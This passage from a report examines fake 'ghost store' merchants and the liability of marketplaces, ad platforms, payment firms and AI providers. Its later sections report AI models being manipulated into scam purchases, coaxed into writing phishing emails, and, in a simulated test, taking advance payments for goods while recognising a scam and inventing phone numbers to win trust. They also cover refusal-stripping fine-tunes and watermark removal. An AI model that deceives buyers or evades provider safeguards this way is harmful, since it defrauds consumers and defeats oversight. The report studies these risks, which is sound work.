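The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires marketplaces to collect information from traders regardless of their sales. Before a trader can sell anything, the marketplace must obtain the trader's name, address, telephone number, email, identity document, payment account and any trade registration number, along with a promise to offer only lawful goods. It must make its best efforts to check these details, for example against free official databases, and must show most of them on the listing. It must also design its pages so that traders can give the information consumer law requires, and spot-check products against official databases of illegal goods. Small marketplaces are mostly exempt.

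The DSA also has a weaker counterpart to Section 230. A company that stores other people's content is not liable for it unless it knows that the content is illegal and fails to act quickly. A complaint counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful company to see the illegality without detailed legal analysis. "Illegal content" includes information connected with unlawful selling, so an advert with a false closing-down notice qualifies. ÖIAT's report to Meta about nine variants of one ghost store's page therefore looks like the sort of notice that can end the exemption. Even without the exemption, a buyer would need a rule of national law that made Meta responsible for the loss. The DSA also forbids governments to require platforms to monitor everything they host.

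A marketplace can also lose the exemption without a warning. For consumer law claims, this happens if an average consumer would think the marketplace is the seller. The Product Liability Directive uses the same test. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses protection if it takes an active role, such as improving the presentation of particular offers. An ad platform seems to go considerably further if its AI adds a claim to George's advert that he has spent fifty years at the workbench, although the Court does not appear to have ruled on a generative tool.

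The Court narrowed the exemption again in *Russmedia* (2025), after a classified-ads site published an advert falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. It held that the site could not use the exemption to escape data protection law, and that the site had to check, before publishing such sensitive material, that the advertiser was the person shown. This helps real people whose identities sellers steal, but an invented persona like George has no personal data to protect.

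The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Its decisions against marketplaces have mostly concerned the goods sold. In June 2025 AliExpress made binding commitments that included better checks on its traders, but in July 2026 the Commission fined it €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. This was the largest DSA fine so far, according to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026).

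The Commission also fined Temu €200 million, then in October 2026 accepted the company's plan to fix the problems. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes five measures. Among other things, Temu will examine whether its recommendation systems spread illegal goods and whether sellers use its features to promote them. Three weeks later, the Commission charged Temu with failing to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against illegal products, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. The earlier fine had followed a case about how Temu assessed the risk of illegal products.

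A wearable cap is not an illegal product, and none of these decisions depended on a seller being invented. The decisions could still help the cap buyer indirectly, because a marketplace that tests its listings for illegal goods also has a better chance of noticing that three craftsmen have the same biography.

### The shop outside the marketplace

The INFORM Act applies only to platforms that have an agreement with consumers about using them to buy goods. Someone who buys from George's own website usually has no agreement with the store builder, and may not know which one George uses. Under the DSA, a store builder is normally a hosting service. It must accept and decide on complaints about illegal content, but it doesn't have to collect a trader's identity documents or show the trader's address to buyers. One company can be both a store builder and a marketplace. Shopify hosts separate shops,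 but it also runs an app, Shop, where people can browse many merchants and pay in one place, which looks much more like a marketplace.

European consumer authorities dealt with this gap by negotiating with Shopify, which promised in 2022 to change its templates to encourage merchants to give contact details, set up a quick way for authorities to report illegal shops, and hand over a merchant's company details when an authority asked. The last promise is the most useful against a ghost store, because a seller can respond to a template's prompt with a false address, as Aluné did by claiming one between Chanel and Versace.

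Authorities in the EU can also order a host to restrict access to a site, or a registry to delete its web address, if nothing else would stop serious harm to consumers. These orders do not recover anyone's money, and the seller can open another shop under a new name.

The DSA requires online platforms to show, on each advert, on whose behalf it is running and who paid for it. This disclosure allowed The Journal to examine the pages behind the "Irish" shops. But the rule does not require platforms to check advertisers' identity documents, as marketplaces must do for their traders. Only the largest platforms have a broader duty to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and checking advertisers could be one way to meet it.

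Taiwan went further in a 2024 law, which requires large ad platforms to verify their advertisers. Reuters, citing Meta's internal documents, reported that scam adverts in Taiwan fell sharply afterwards, but that some of the adverts Meta blocked there appeared in other countries instead. This is good evidence that verifying advertisers reduces scam adverts, and that one country's law may push some of them into other countries.

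### Australia's warnings

Australia has treated ghost stores as a distinct problem for longer than most countries. In July 2025, the ACCC issued public warnings about everly-melbourne.com, willowandgrace-adelaide.com, sophie-claire.com and doublebayboutique.com. It alleged that the operators were not in Melbourne, Adelaide or Double Bay, were not closing down, and were selling goods of lower quality than they advertised.

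A regulator can issue a public warning quickly because it needs only reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, likely harm to somebody, and a public interest in issuing the warning. It doesn't have to find the operator or prove its case in court. The warning imposes no penalty, and the ACCC's letters to Meta and Shopify were requests with no legal force.

The ACCC does not appear to have taken a ghost store to court since then, and its record against platforms is not encouraging. In 2022 it sued Meta over scam adverts that used the faces of Australian celebrities. Maddocks' *Misleading or deceptive advertising* (2026), a law firm's review of the previous year, discusses the case under a heading in which the ACCC "unfollows" Meta, which suggests that the regulator has dropped the case. The review also found that the ACCC was less active on consumer protection generally while it brought in new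 merger rules.

Jeweller Magazine's *Business owner takes legal action over ghost store scammers* (2026) reports that a business owner has since sued Shopify in Australia, alleging that the company refused to remove two ghost stores that copied his website and designs. The case could show what a store builder must do after a specific complaint. It would be less help to buyers deceived by an invented store such as George's Caps, which copied nobody's website and so has no rightful owner to complain. Law360's *Meta Ads Lifted Images For Knockoff Products, Suit Says* describes an American maker of horse and pet grooming tools that is suing Meta over adverts for counterfeits, which allegedly used pictures from its website.

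Australia's parliament passed a Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. Companies in industries the government designates must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with maximum penalties of A$50 million or more. The government intends to start with banks, telecoms companies and social media, which leaves out store builders.

### Santa Clara and Rhode Island against Meta

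In the United States, governments have sued the ad platform Meta. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs (2025) accused it of knowingly exposing users to fraud. Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, sued on 11 May 2026, and on 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case. By then a non-profit, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), had also sued Meta in Washington, DC.

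Both governments rely heavily on the internal documents that Reuters described in late 2025. The 10% projection includes adverts for banned goods as well as scams, and the figures for scams alone are smaller. Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) cites Meta's estimates that it showed people 15 billion scam adverts a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Those estimates cover the adverts with the clearest signs of fraud. About 3.5 billion people use Meta's services each day, so 15 billion is roughly four adverts per person.

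The more damaging documents concern Meta's response. According to the county, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and noted that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk. Beijing Tengze, a Chinese advertiser, was among Meta's 200 largest customers even though Meta had found that more than half of the company's adverts broke the rules on deception. Meta charged the company more for its adverts. Reuters found that the company's registered address did not exist.

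Meta could have checked the identity of every advertiser, which would have been cheaper than judging every advert. The checks would have cost about $2 billion and up to 5% of revenue, and Meta's staff believed that they would reduce scams. The county contrasts Meta with Google, which began universal checks in 2020 and was verifying 90% of its advertisers within five years, whereas only 55% of Meta's 2024 revenue came from verified advertisers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts advertisers and the other counts revenue. Stanciuc reports that Rhode Island makes the same criticism, alleging that a banned advertiser can return as soon as it supplies a new email address or telephone number.

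Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers is easier to defend than its refusal to verify them. If Meta banned every advertiser it thought 60% likely to be a fraud, and its estimates were accurate, four in ten of those it banned would be honest, and some would be small shops that depend on Facebook for customers. Asking all of these advertisers for proof of identity instead would harm the honest ones much less, and would make it harder for banned advertisers to return.

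Meta's figures may not include ghost stores at all. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta concluded that only about a quarter broke its policies. It said the others, which included adverts offering 80% off a designer brand, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". If Meta didn't count those as violations, it probably would not count a fictional cap maker's clearance sale either, and the 15 billion would be an underestimate for this subject.

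Neither government has said that it obtained the documents itself. Santa Clara's lawyers write that their allegations rest on their own investigation and "review of publicly available documents", which means mostly journalism. That is normal for a complaint, but Meta has not yet had to produce the originals or explain them under oath. In its reply to the county, Meta said that the Reuters reporting "distorts our motives" and ignores its daily work against scams (Fortune, 2026). It called Rhode Island's suit "unfounded". Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Meta's spokesman also said the attorney general had refused to engage with the company and had hired an outside law firm to "concoct" a case. Meta says that it removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing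 how many scam adverts ran in total and how many people saw the removed ones before they were taken down.

The lawsuits rely on ordinary consumer law. Santa Clara is suing under California's False Advertising Law and Unfair Competition Law, which let public lawyers seek an injunction, refunds and up to $2,500 per violation. Rhode Island is suing under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta told consumers and regulators it had strong tools for finding and removing scams while refusing to use some of them. The state also wants restitution, the profits from the adverts and a court-appointed monitor.

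Each government accuses Meta both of lying about its own efforts and of taking part in the scams, by targeting the adverts and letting its AI tools write some of them. Santa Clara points out that Meta warns advertisers in its terms that the AI's output may be misleading, yet claims ownership rights over that output.

The accusation of lying is safer for the governments, because the statements are Meta's own and Section 230 has little to do with them. The accusation of taking part in the scams is easier to challenge, even after *Bouck*. Eric Goldman, quoted in American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, thinks Section 230 could still protect Meta in Santa Clara's case. The county must also overcome Emery v. Visa, although the allegation that Meta's software composed adverts supports the accusation of taking part more strongly than anything in Visa's case.

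If the governments win only on the claim that Meta lied, it could comply by correcting its public statements and keep running the adverts. The penalties might still change its behaviour. The day before Rhode Island sued, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay that state $25 billion for misleading consumers about privacy. A company that weighs $1 billion in fines against $7 billion a year in revenue would have to reconsider if it faced penalties of that size.

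### What payment firms check, and who gets their money back

The cap seller does have to identify themselves to one company, the payment firm. Money laundering laws and card network rules require the firm to know who owns a business before handling its money, so it collects a legal name, the owners' identities and a bank account. Store builders often offer payment services themselves or through a partner, so a store builder that tells buyers nothing about George may hold the seller's passport and account number.

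Payment firms' checks on merchants protect the payment system by establishing who will receive the money and whether that person is on a sanctions list. A firm may also look at what the shop sells, but an ordinary product such as flat caps raises no concern, and no payment firm has a duty to verify that the merchant pictured on the site is a real person.

After the sale, the payment firm's main source of information is the chargeback, in which the buyer's bank reverses a card payment and the seller has to justify keeping the money. Card networks put merchants with too many disputes on a watch list, and their payment firms may drop them. Visa's current programme, begun in 2025, flags a merchant only if its fraud reports and disputes reach both 1,500 in a month and a set share of its sales. A seller who splits sales among George's, Henry's and Walter's Caps can keep each shop below 1,500.

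Chargebacks work well when nothing arrives. Dynamic Business' *Why that 'local' store closing down sale might be a total scam* quotes Martyna Lazar, Visa's head of risk for the region, telling victims of ghost stores that they could dispute a charge for "undelivered goods". But many ghost store complaints are about goods that did arrive. The cap buyer has to claim instead that the goods were not as described, and usually has to try to settle with the seller first and return the cap or offer to. The seller then sends the bank a tracking record and the product listing.

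If the listing says "flat cap, grey, one size" and a grey flat cap arrives, the goods match the listing. George appears on another page, and a bank employee comparing the listing with the goods may never consider him. A buyer has a much better chance by ignoring George and disputing a claim about the cap itself, such as "handmade" or "pure wool", with a photograph of a label that contradicts it. Haggling over the partial refunds that these shops offer uses up the time limit for a dispute, and a buyer who accepts 15% may have settled the complaint.

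Beyond the card networks' rules, the law gives little extra help to the buyer of a $60 cap. In the United States, a cardholder can dispute a credit card charge for goods not delivered as agreed, but the regulations exclude disputes about the quality of goods the buyer has accepted. A separate right lets buyers raise against the card company any claim they have against the seller, but generally only for purchases of more than $50 made in the buyer's home state or within 100 miles of home. In the UK, a credit card company shares liability for a seller's misrepresentation only if the item cost more than £100. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund many victims who sent a bank transfer to a fraudster, but the scheme excludes card payments and ordinary disputes over goods.

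### When a payment firm answers for a merchant's fraud

American regulators have held payment companies responsible on much the same grounds as other suppliers. In FTC v. Neovi (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered a website, heavily used by fraudsters, that let people create and send cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. The court held that the company had itself caused the injury, and so had acted unfairly under Section 5, even though it had deceived nobody. In June 2025, the payment company Paddle agreed to pay $5 million to settle the FTC's allegations that it had processed payments for tech-support scams despite warning signs.

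*Neovi* matters beyond payments because it is a better precedent for software that anyone can use than a case about a false wool label. But the cheques themselves were used to steal, and the company had frozen thousands of accounts for fraud, so it could hardly claim ignorance. A payment firm that receives occasional complaints about disappointing caps has had much weaker warning.

The EU is about to change who pays for some kinds of fraud. In November 2025 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a Payment Services Regulation, which the Commission had proposed in 2023. When a fraudster poses as a customer's bank and persuades the customer to make a payment, the bank will have to refund it. The bank will be able to recover its money from an online platform if the fraud began with content that the platform left up after being told about it. Very large platforms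 will also have to check that anyone advertising financial services is authorised to sell them.

The agreement needed formal adoption, followed by a long transition, so none of these rules binds a platform yet. They also won't cover the cap shop, because the platform is liable to a bank that has refunded its customer, and a bank has no duty to refund someone who knowingly paid George's Caps. Legislators could extend the idea to purchase scams fairly easily. Unlike a single buyer, a bank handles enough cases to make pursuing Meta worthwhile, and because the rules require a prior warning, platforms aren't liable for fraud nobody had reported. Deciding when an overpriced cap counts as fraud would be harder, and banks would resist refunding every bad purchase.

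### Do identity checks survive AI?

All these duties depend on a company being able to tell a real seller from an invented one. PYMNTS's *AI Fakes the Founder and Keeps the Money* reports Visa's warning that criminals use generative AI to create synthetic identities, deepfake videos and forged documents that get past the usual checks. 404 Media had already reported in early 2024 that a site called OnlyFake was selling generated pictures of identity documents for $15, and that one had passed a cryptocurrency exchange's checks.

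A check that only looks at a picture is therefore weak, and AI will probably make it weaker. Checks that don't depend on appearances hold up better. A forged licence fails if its number is missing from the issuer's database, which is one reason the DSA points marketplaces to official registers. A bank account has to exist and receive money. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets around the end of 2026, and each wallet carries the issuing authority's digital signature, which no image model can imitate. But a seller in Guangzhou will not have a wallet, and a real person's stolen details can pass a database check.

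TikTok rejected 1.4 million seller applications in the first half of 2025 and removed about 700,000 existing sellers, according to company figures reported by PYMNTS. The removals show that many bad sellers pass the entry check or start behaving badly after it. The figures do not show how many of the rejected applicants or removed sellers used AI.

Forged documents may be a minor problem with ghost stores, because the cap seller doesn't need any. A real trading company in Guangzhou can submit its genuine licence, its real director's passport and a working bank account, pass every check, and then put George on the website. The checks verify the company, not the persona the buyer sees. They would become useful to buyers if the firm that made them had to display the result beside the persona, so that a page about a retiring craftsman also gave the name and country of the company taking the money.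 European marketplaces already have to do something close to this.

A seller who wants to hide can rent someone else's account. Santa Clara alleges that some of Meta's approved business partners rented accounts in good standing to advertisers, who could replace an account once Meta banned it. Checking identities when an account opens doesn't prevent this, so a platform would also have to check who is using the account later.

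Paid badges can make the problem worse. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA, partly because anyone could buy its blue "verified" tick without X meaningfully checking who they were. According to Santa Clara County, Meta worried that checking everyone for free would undercut its own "Verified for Business" badge, for which it charged up to $349.99 a month.

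### When an AI assistant does the shopping

Model providers have begun to recommend products and take part in sales, which could make them intermediaries. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let American ChatGPT users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation. The merchant remained the seller, handled payment and delivery, and paid OpenAI a fee on each sale. In 2026 OpenAI also began testing adverts in ChatGPT. Selling adverts makes it an ad platform, so the arguments against Meta also apply to it.

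To test whether an AI assistant would protect a shopper, the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. *Scamlexity* (2025) reports that in some runs Comet treated the shop as suspicious or asked the user to finish the purchase. In others it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the order. Guardio sells protection against this kind of threat and tested only one AI browser, and newer models may be more careful. But the fake shop had errors that an attentive person could have noticed.

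In a larger experiment, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers had AI agents acting for customers deal with agents acting for businesses, some of which tried to manipulate them with fake credentials or claims of popularity. Resistance varied widely between models, and the weaker ones could be led to pay the manipulator. Such claims serve the same purpose as George's fifty years in the trade. An assistant has no sentimental reason to tip a retiring craftsman, but it may take his biography as evidence of quality.

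Whether the provider then has a marketplace's duties depends on the design. An assistant with a checkout fits much of the INFORM Act's definition of a marketplace, since it helps outside sellers make sales and its terms govern how consumers use it. But when working out which sellers it must identify, a marketplace only has to count sales for which it or its payment processor handled the payment. Under OpenAI's original arrangement, the merchant charged the card through its own payment firm, so arguably no sales counted and OpenAI did not have to identify any sellers. That result makes little sense for the buyer, who saw one company throughout.

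Under the DSA, an assistant that searches the web and suggests George's Caps resembles a search engine, which has no duty to identify traders. An assistant that stores merchants' product lists, shows them to any user and takes orders is much closer to a marketplace. It's unsettled whether answers in a private conversation count as spreading information "to the public", as the definition requires. The hosting exemption fits poorly in either case, because it covers information that someone else provided. If the assistant rephrases the seller's lie that George has made caps by hand since 1973, the provider has supplied the wording that the shopper reads.

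Since 2022, EU consumer law has treated paid placements in search results as always unfair unless they are clearly disclosed. A provider that took money to rank the cap shop first without clearly saying so would break that rule even if everything it said about the shop were true.

Amazon filed the best-known lawsuit over shopping agents against Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet entered Amazon's site disguised as an ordinary browser. The dispute is over whether a shop can keep agents out. It is not about protecting buyers from sellers, and it leaves open what an agent's maker owes the person the agent shops for.

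A buyer who asks an assistant for a handmade cap is in a much stronger position than George's other customers, because that buyer is the assistant provider's own customer, has agreed to its terms and has relied on its advice. The contract claims that survived against Meta in *Calise* are one model for such a case, although the provider's terms will usually warn that the assistant's answers may be wrong. Buyers who gave the assistant their card may also be unable to call the payment unauthorised, since they authorised the assistant to make it.

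## What can a model provider see and stop?

A model provider usually cannot tell from one request whether a retiring craftsman's farewell message is fiction, honest advertising or fraud. It learns more by looking at the account that sent the request or at outside complaints.

### A single request

When a request arrives, the provider has its text, the earlier conversation and a few account details. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described the usual checks in Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025). A filter checks the request before it reaches the model, the model is trained to refuse harmful work, and another filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Willner called these defences "deeply imperfect", partly because a company that blocks too many legitimate requests loses customers. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI,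 told Reuters, "Whoever has the least restrictive policies, that's an advantage for getting traffic."

Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025), one of several tests of how well AI tools resist helping scammers, put ChatGPT, Claude and the AI site builder Lovable through the same scripted conversation. In it, a beginner asks for text messages and a fake Microsoft login page to steal passwords. Testers scored each tool by how much usable help it gave, on a scale where 10 means complete resistance. ChatGPT scored 8, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8. Lovable did worst partly because it publishes what it builds, so the fake page was online at once.

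Reuters reporters, working with Harvard researcher Fred Heiding, asked six chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. Most refused openly fraudulent requests, but all six eventually wrote deceptive emails. A chatbot could refuse a request in one session and write the email in the next. The reporters picked the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, and they and Heiding sent these to 108 volunteers. About 11% clicked on a link. Because of that selection, comparing this rate with the 5.8% of employees who fell for simulated phishing emails sent by clients of the security firm Proofpoint proves little.

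The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a larger test and got more reassuring results. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models twelve questions in a row about running a romance scam, impersonating a chief executive or stealing an identity. They graded each answer from one to six, where four means material that a criminal could use immediately. About 88.5% of answers scored two or less, and 5.6% scored four or more.

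The reassurance doesn't extend to the cap seller, who never states a criminal purpose. The models gave more help when the questions stated no such purpose, by 0.86 of a point on average. They also distinguished honest from criminal requests less clearly for persuasion than for hacking, which is understandable, since advertising is persuasion.

The newest test is the closest to a fake merchant. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play the seller in a common scam, in which someone offers free patio furniture, takes a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The same model played the buyer, in four versions from trusting to wary. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

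xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time. Three other models hardly ever refused, but the buyer fared very differently with each. In 120 conversations per model, the buyer paid OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro 90 times, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 78 times and Claude Opus 5.5 only 25 times. Opus usually stayed in the conversation and agreed to payment on delivery. A test that counted only refusals would have rated the three almost equal.

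The most cautious buyer wanted evidence of a real person who could be found, and some models invented one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not been told to create a false identity, but it made up a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer, who paid in all 16.

The 61% figure calls for caution because the buyers were also models and knew they were in a simulation. The seller's instructions told the model to push for advance payment and discourage collection, but never said that the furniture would not arrive. In 133 conversations the model recognised a possible scam and took the money anyway, once on the grounds that "I do intend to deliver". That is a poor excuse, but nothing in the instructions contradicted it, and an honest seller could have written much the same instructions. The models had no such excuse for giving buyers phone numbers they had invented.

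Opus's answer is useful because it protects the buyer whether or not the seller is honest. A similar approach could work for shop copy. A chatbot could write the craftsman's farewell but leave the name, the years in the trade and the closing date blank for the seller to fill in. This would take an honest seller half a minute, and a novelist could have the chatbot fill in the blanks by saying the text was for a novel. The cap seller would still type in false details, but the model would not have invented them.

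### A million requests a day

When fraud is rare, a filter that refuses or flags requests by their text alone can catch more honest requests than fraudulent ones. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests for shop copy a day, and fraudsters send 0.1% of them, or 1,000. A filter that catches 90% of the fraudulent requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 fraudulent requests and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged requests would be fraudulent.

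If the provider blocked everything the filter flagged, it would turn away eleven honest users for every fraudster. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes instead would take about 227 people working eight-hour days. For half of its flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,100 honest requests.

Even this overstates the filter's accuracy, because no software can pick out 90% of fraudulent requests if honest people send the same words. For George's farewell letter, a filter that reads only the text would do no better than choosing at random, and 0.1% of its flags would be right.

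Information from outside the text changes the calculation. Suppose 40% of fraudulent requests and 1% of honest ones come from groups of accounts linked by a shared payment card or device. Honest accounts can be linked because marketing agencies write for many shops. Suppose also that 5% of fraudulent requests and 0.05% of honest ones are for shops that someone has complained about. These rates are invented to illustrate the calculation.

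| Requests | Fraudulent | Honest | Share that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the filter | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Flagged, from linked accounts | 360 | 100 | 78% |
| Flagged, with a complaint | 45 | 5 | 90% |

Ten people could review the 460 flagged requests from linked accounts in a day. Reviewing only these is more accurate, but the provider misses more fraud because the complaints lead to only 45 of the 1,000 fraudulent requests. The calculation also assumes that honest shops wrongly flagged by the filter are no more likely than other honest shops to attract complaints. A real closing-down sale with melodramatic copy might well be flagged and also attract complaints.

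Complaints and links between accounts work best together. A complaint about George's Caps may lead to one account, and that account's payment card may lead to the accounts that wrote for Henry and Walter. If half the accounts linked to a confirmed fraudster are fraudulent, the same filter would be right about 99% of the time on requests from those accounts.

### What the companies have disclosed

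Providers do investigate accounts in this way. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a propaganda case in which users who wrote in Simplified Chinese and disguised their location asked ChatGPT for English comments in the voices of Americans. OpenAI's investigators found the comments on X. A provider could similarly search the web for George's letter a few days after its model wrote it. Language and location alone would prove little, because honest exporters in China also need English adverts.

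None of the big providers appears to have published how many accounts it has banned for inventing shops or reviews. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had spent the previous three months disrupting scam networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One of them, apparently in Cambodia, used AI to make its existing work more efficient (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). The scam case closest to a fake merchant in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is an invented dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia.

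OpenAI has also said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The comparison probably understates how often people use it to run scams. A shopper who asks whether a website is a scam is easy to count, but the cap seller's request looks like ordinary copywriting and would probably be missed.

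Anthropic (2025) described a store selling stolen card details, a romance scam bot and a service that supplied synthetic identities. Its September 2026 report contains one scam case, a network of dating apps. Anthropic can produce counts when it chooses to. In June 2026 it analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and noted that these were a subset of its bans.

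Google's 2025 threat reports dealt mainly with state-backed hackers and propaganda. Its advertising business reported suspending 39.2 million advertiser accounts in 2024, but that total doesn't show which advertisers had used Gemini. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* report of April 2025 described AI-generated shops and customer reviews. The company said it had stopped $4 billion in fraud attempts in a year, a figure that covers far more than misuse of its AI models.

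These disclosures also leave out how long the accounts had been running, how much the victims lost and how many honest users the companies banned by mistake. They are not a random sample either. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so it would probably leave out a cap shop.

### Businesses that build on the model

A provider that sells access to its model through a software interface may never deal with the merchant. It has its business customer's name and payment details, and it sees the standing instructions that the customer's product sends with each request. If that product invents shop founders, those instructions might be the best evidence available, since they would describe its purpose.

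The instructions can also look harmless. In the dating case, Anthropic found that a Chinese studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 personas, advertised as fully human, across over 20 apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. Their instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic concluded that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Because the lie was in the advertising, a provider could have found it by comparing the apps' public descriptions with the instructions. Anthropic did not explain how it first detected the network.

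Checking an account holder's identity helps only if the account holder is the one using the model. The studio had bought access through resellers, who rotate accounts to get around Anthropic's rules. In a separate case, one account was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Even if the provider had carefully checked the account holder, it would have learned nothing about those customers.

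AI site builders are better placed to catch scams, because they see the finished page and often host it. Proofpoint told reporters that it had seen "tens of thousands" of Lovable addresses in malicious campaigns since February 2025, according to TechRadar's *Top AI website builder Lovable hit in worrying cyberattack*. Gen Digital found a generated shop imitating Amazon among the scam pages on such services. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) reports that criminals used Vercel's tool to clone Malwarebytes' own brand.

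Lovable later hired Guardio, which had criticized it, and Guardio now scans every site that people create on the platform for phishing and scams. Guardio sells this protection and has not shown how much fraud it stops. A scanner can compare a fake Amazon site with the real one, but there is no original to compare with George's Caps, so the scanner would need other signs, such as a countdown clock that restarts.

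### How well marks survive

European law now generally requires providers to mark what their models generate, but a mark is useful later only if it survives editing and re-uploading.

Watermarks in text weaken when people rewrite it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues tested this in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). After people thoroughly paraphrased a watermarked text, the detector needed an average of about 800 tokens to recognise it at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. That is roughly 600 English words, twice the length of a 300-word biography. A seller who pastes George's story unchanged will probably leave the watermark intact, but one who rewrites it by hand may well erase it, even without meaning to.

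Image watermarks withstand accidental damage much better than deliberate attacks. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023) tested attacks on a watermark known for its resilience. The simpler attacks used for comparison removed no more than 3% of the marks, but the paper's own method removed 93 to 99%. These tests used research systems from 2023, and companies' current marks may be stronger. Still, a provider cannot safely treat a missing mark as evidence that its model did not make the picture.

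Metadata is more fragile, and platforms may ignore it even when it arrives intact. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video, identified as such in its metadata, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

### Complaints and shared findings

A provider can learn the most from a complaint. Somebody who reports George's Caps can supply the web address, the price, the advert and perhaps a photograph of the cap that arrived. The provider can then search its records for an exact phrase, such as the claim that George has worked by hand since 1973, which is far more precise than a filter. This works only if the provider has kept the conversation, and some business customers have contracts under which providers store nothing. If the provider does nothing, what it learned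 from the complaint can also affect its legal liability.

Buyers rarely know which company to complain to. In the clearest example of a provider acting on a complaint, the provider's own product had displayed the shops. ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found copies of British retailers' sites in ChatGPT's search results. OpenAI permanently removed the sites that Ask Silver had flagged, but did not say how it would keep out new ones. Google told Reuters that it had retrained Gemini after learning of the phishing emails, but declined to describe the changes.

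Sharing findings matters because each company holds a different part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. In the dating case, Anthropic told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their app store reviews, and told other AI companies which of their models the studio had used. Similarly, if a provider sent George's letter to a store builder, the builder could check whether it hosted the ghost store's page. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have described doing this for a shop.

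### Models on the seller's own computer

All these measures except training the model require the provider to run the model itself. If the seller downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, the developer has no account to ban and no conversations to search when a complaint arrives. The seller can also remove the filters and usually the watermark, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

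Further training can also remove most of a model's refusals. Two of the 14 models that Mai and colleagues tested had been trained this way, and 22.5% of those two models' answers contained material that a criminal could use immediately or something more advanced, compared with 5.6% across all 14. One of the two models advised the user to be "authentic and honest" while writing a false backstory for a dating profile.

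Anthropic faced the same limit in a surveillance case. A consultant had used Claude to help build a phone-monitoring system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Banning the consultant's account ended that help but did not stop the system. OpenAI found that Chinese influence operators' plans emphasised locally run open-weight models, although the two groups in its June 2026 report had used ChatGPT.

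The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but a cap seller doesn't need the best model. In Squire's test, the three models that most often got money from the wariest buyer, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, are all open-weight. DeepSeek's conversations cost less than half a cent for each payment it obtained. Closed models don't guarantee protection either, since GPT-6.1 Sol Pro got paid in 75% of its conversations.

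Many people who use open-weight models rent them from a hosting company, as Squire did. The host has the customer's payment details and receives every request, so it can refuse requests and investigate or ban customers, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. Only sellers who run the model on their own machines avoid these controls.

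## What duties should fall on model providers?

Hardly anyone defends a company that sells a tool for inventing customers, or one that keeps serving a seller after somebody has shown it the fraud. People disagree about what the maker of a general chatbot owes George's customers before anyone complains, and the answers range from nothing to all of their losses.

### Only the deceiver

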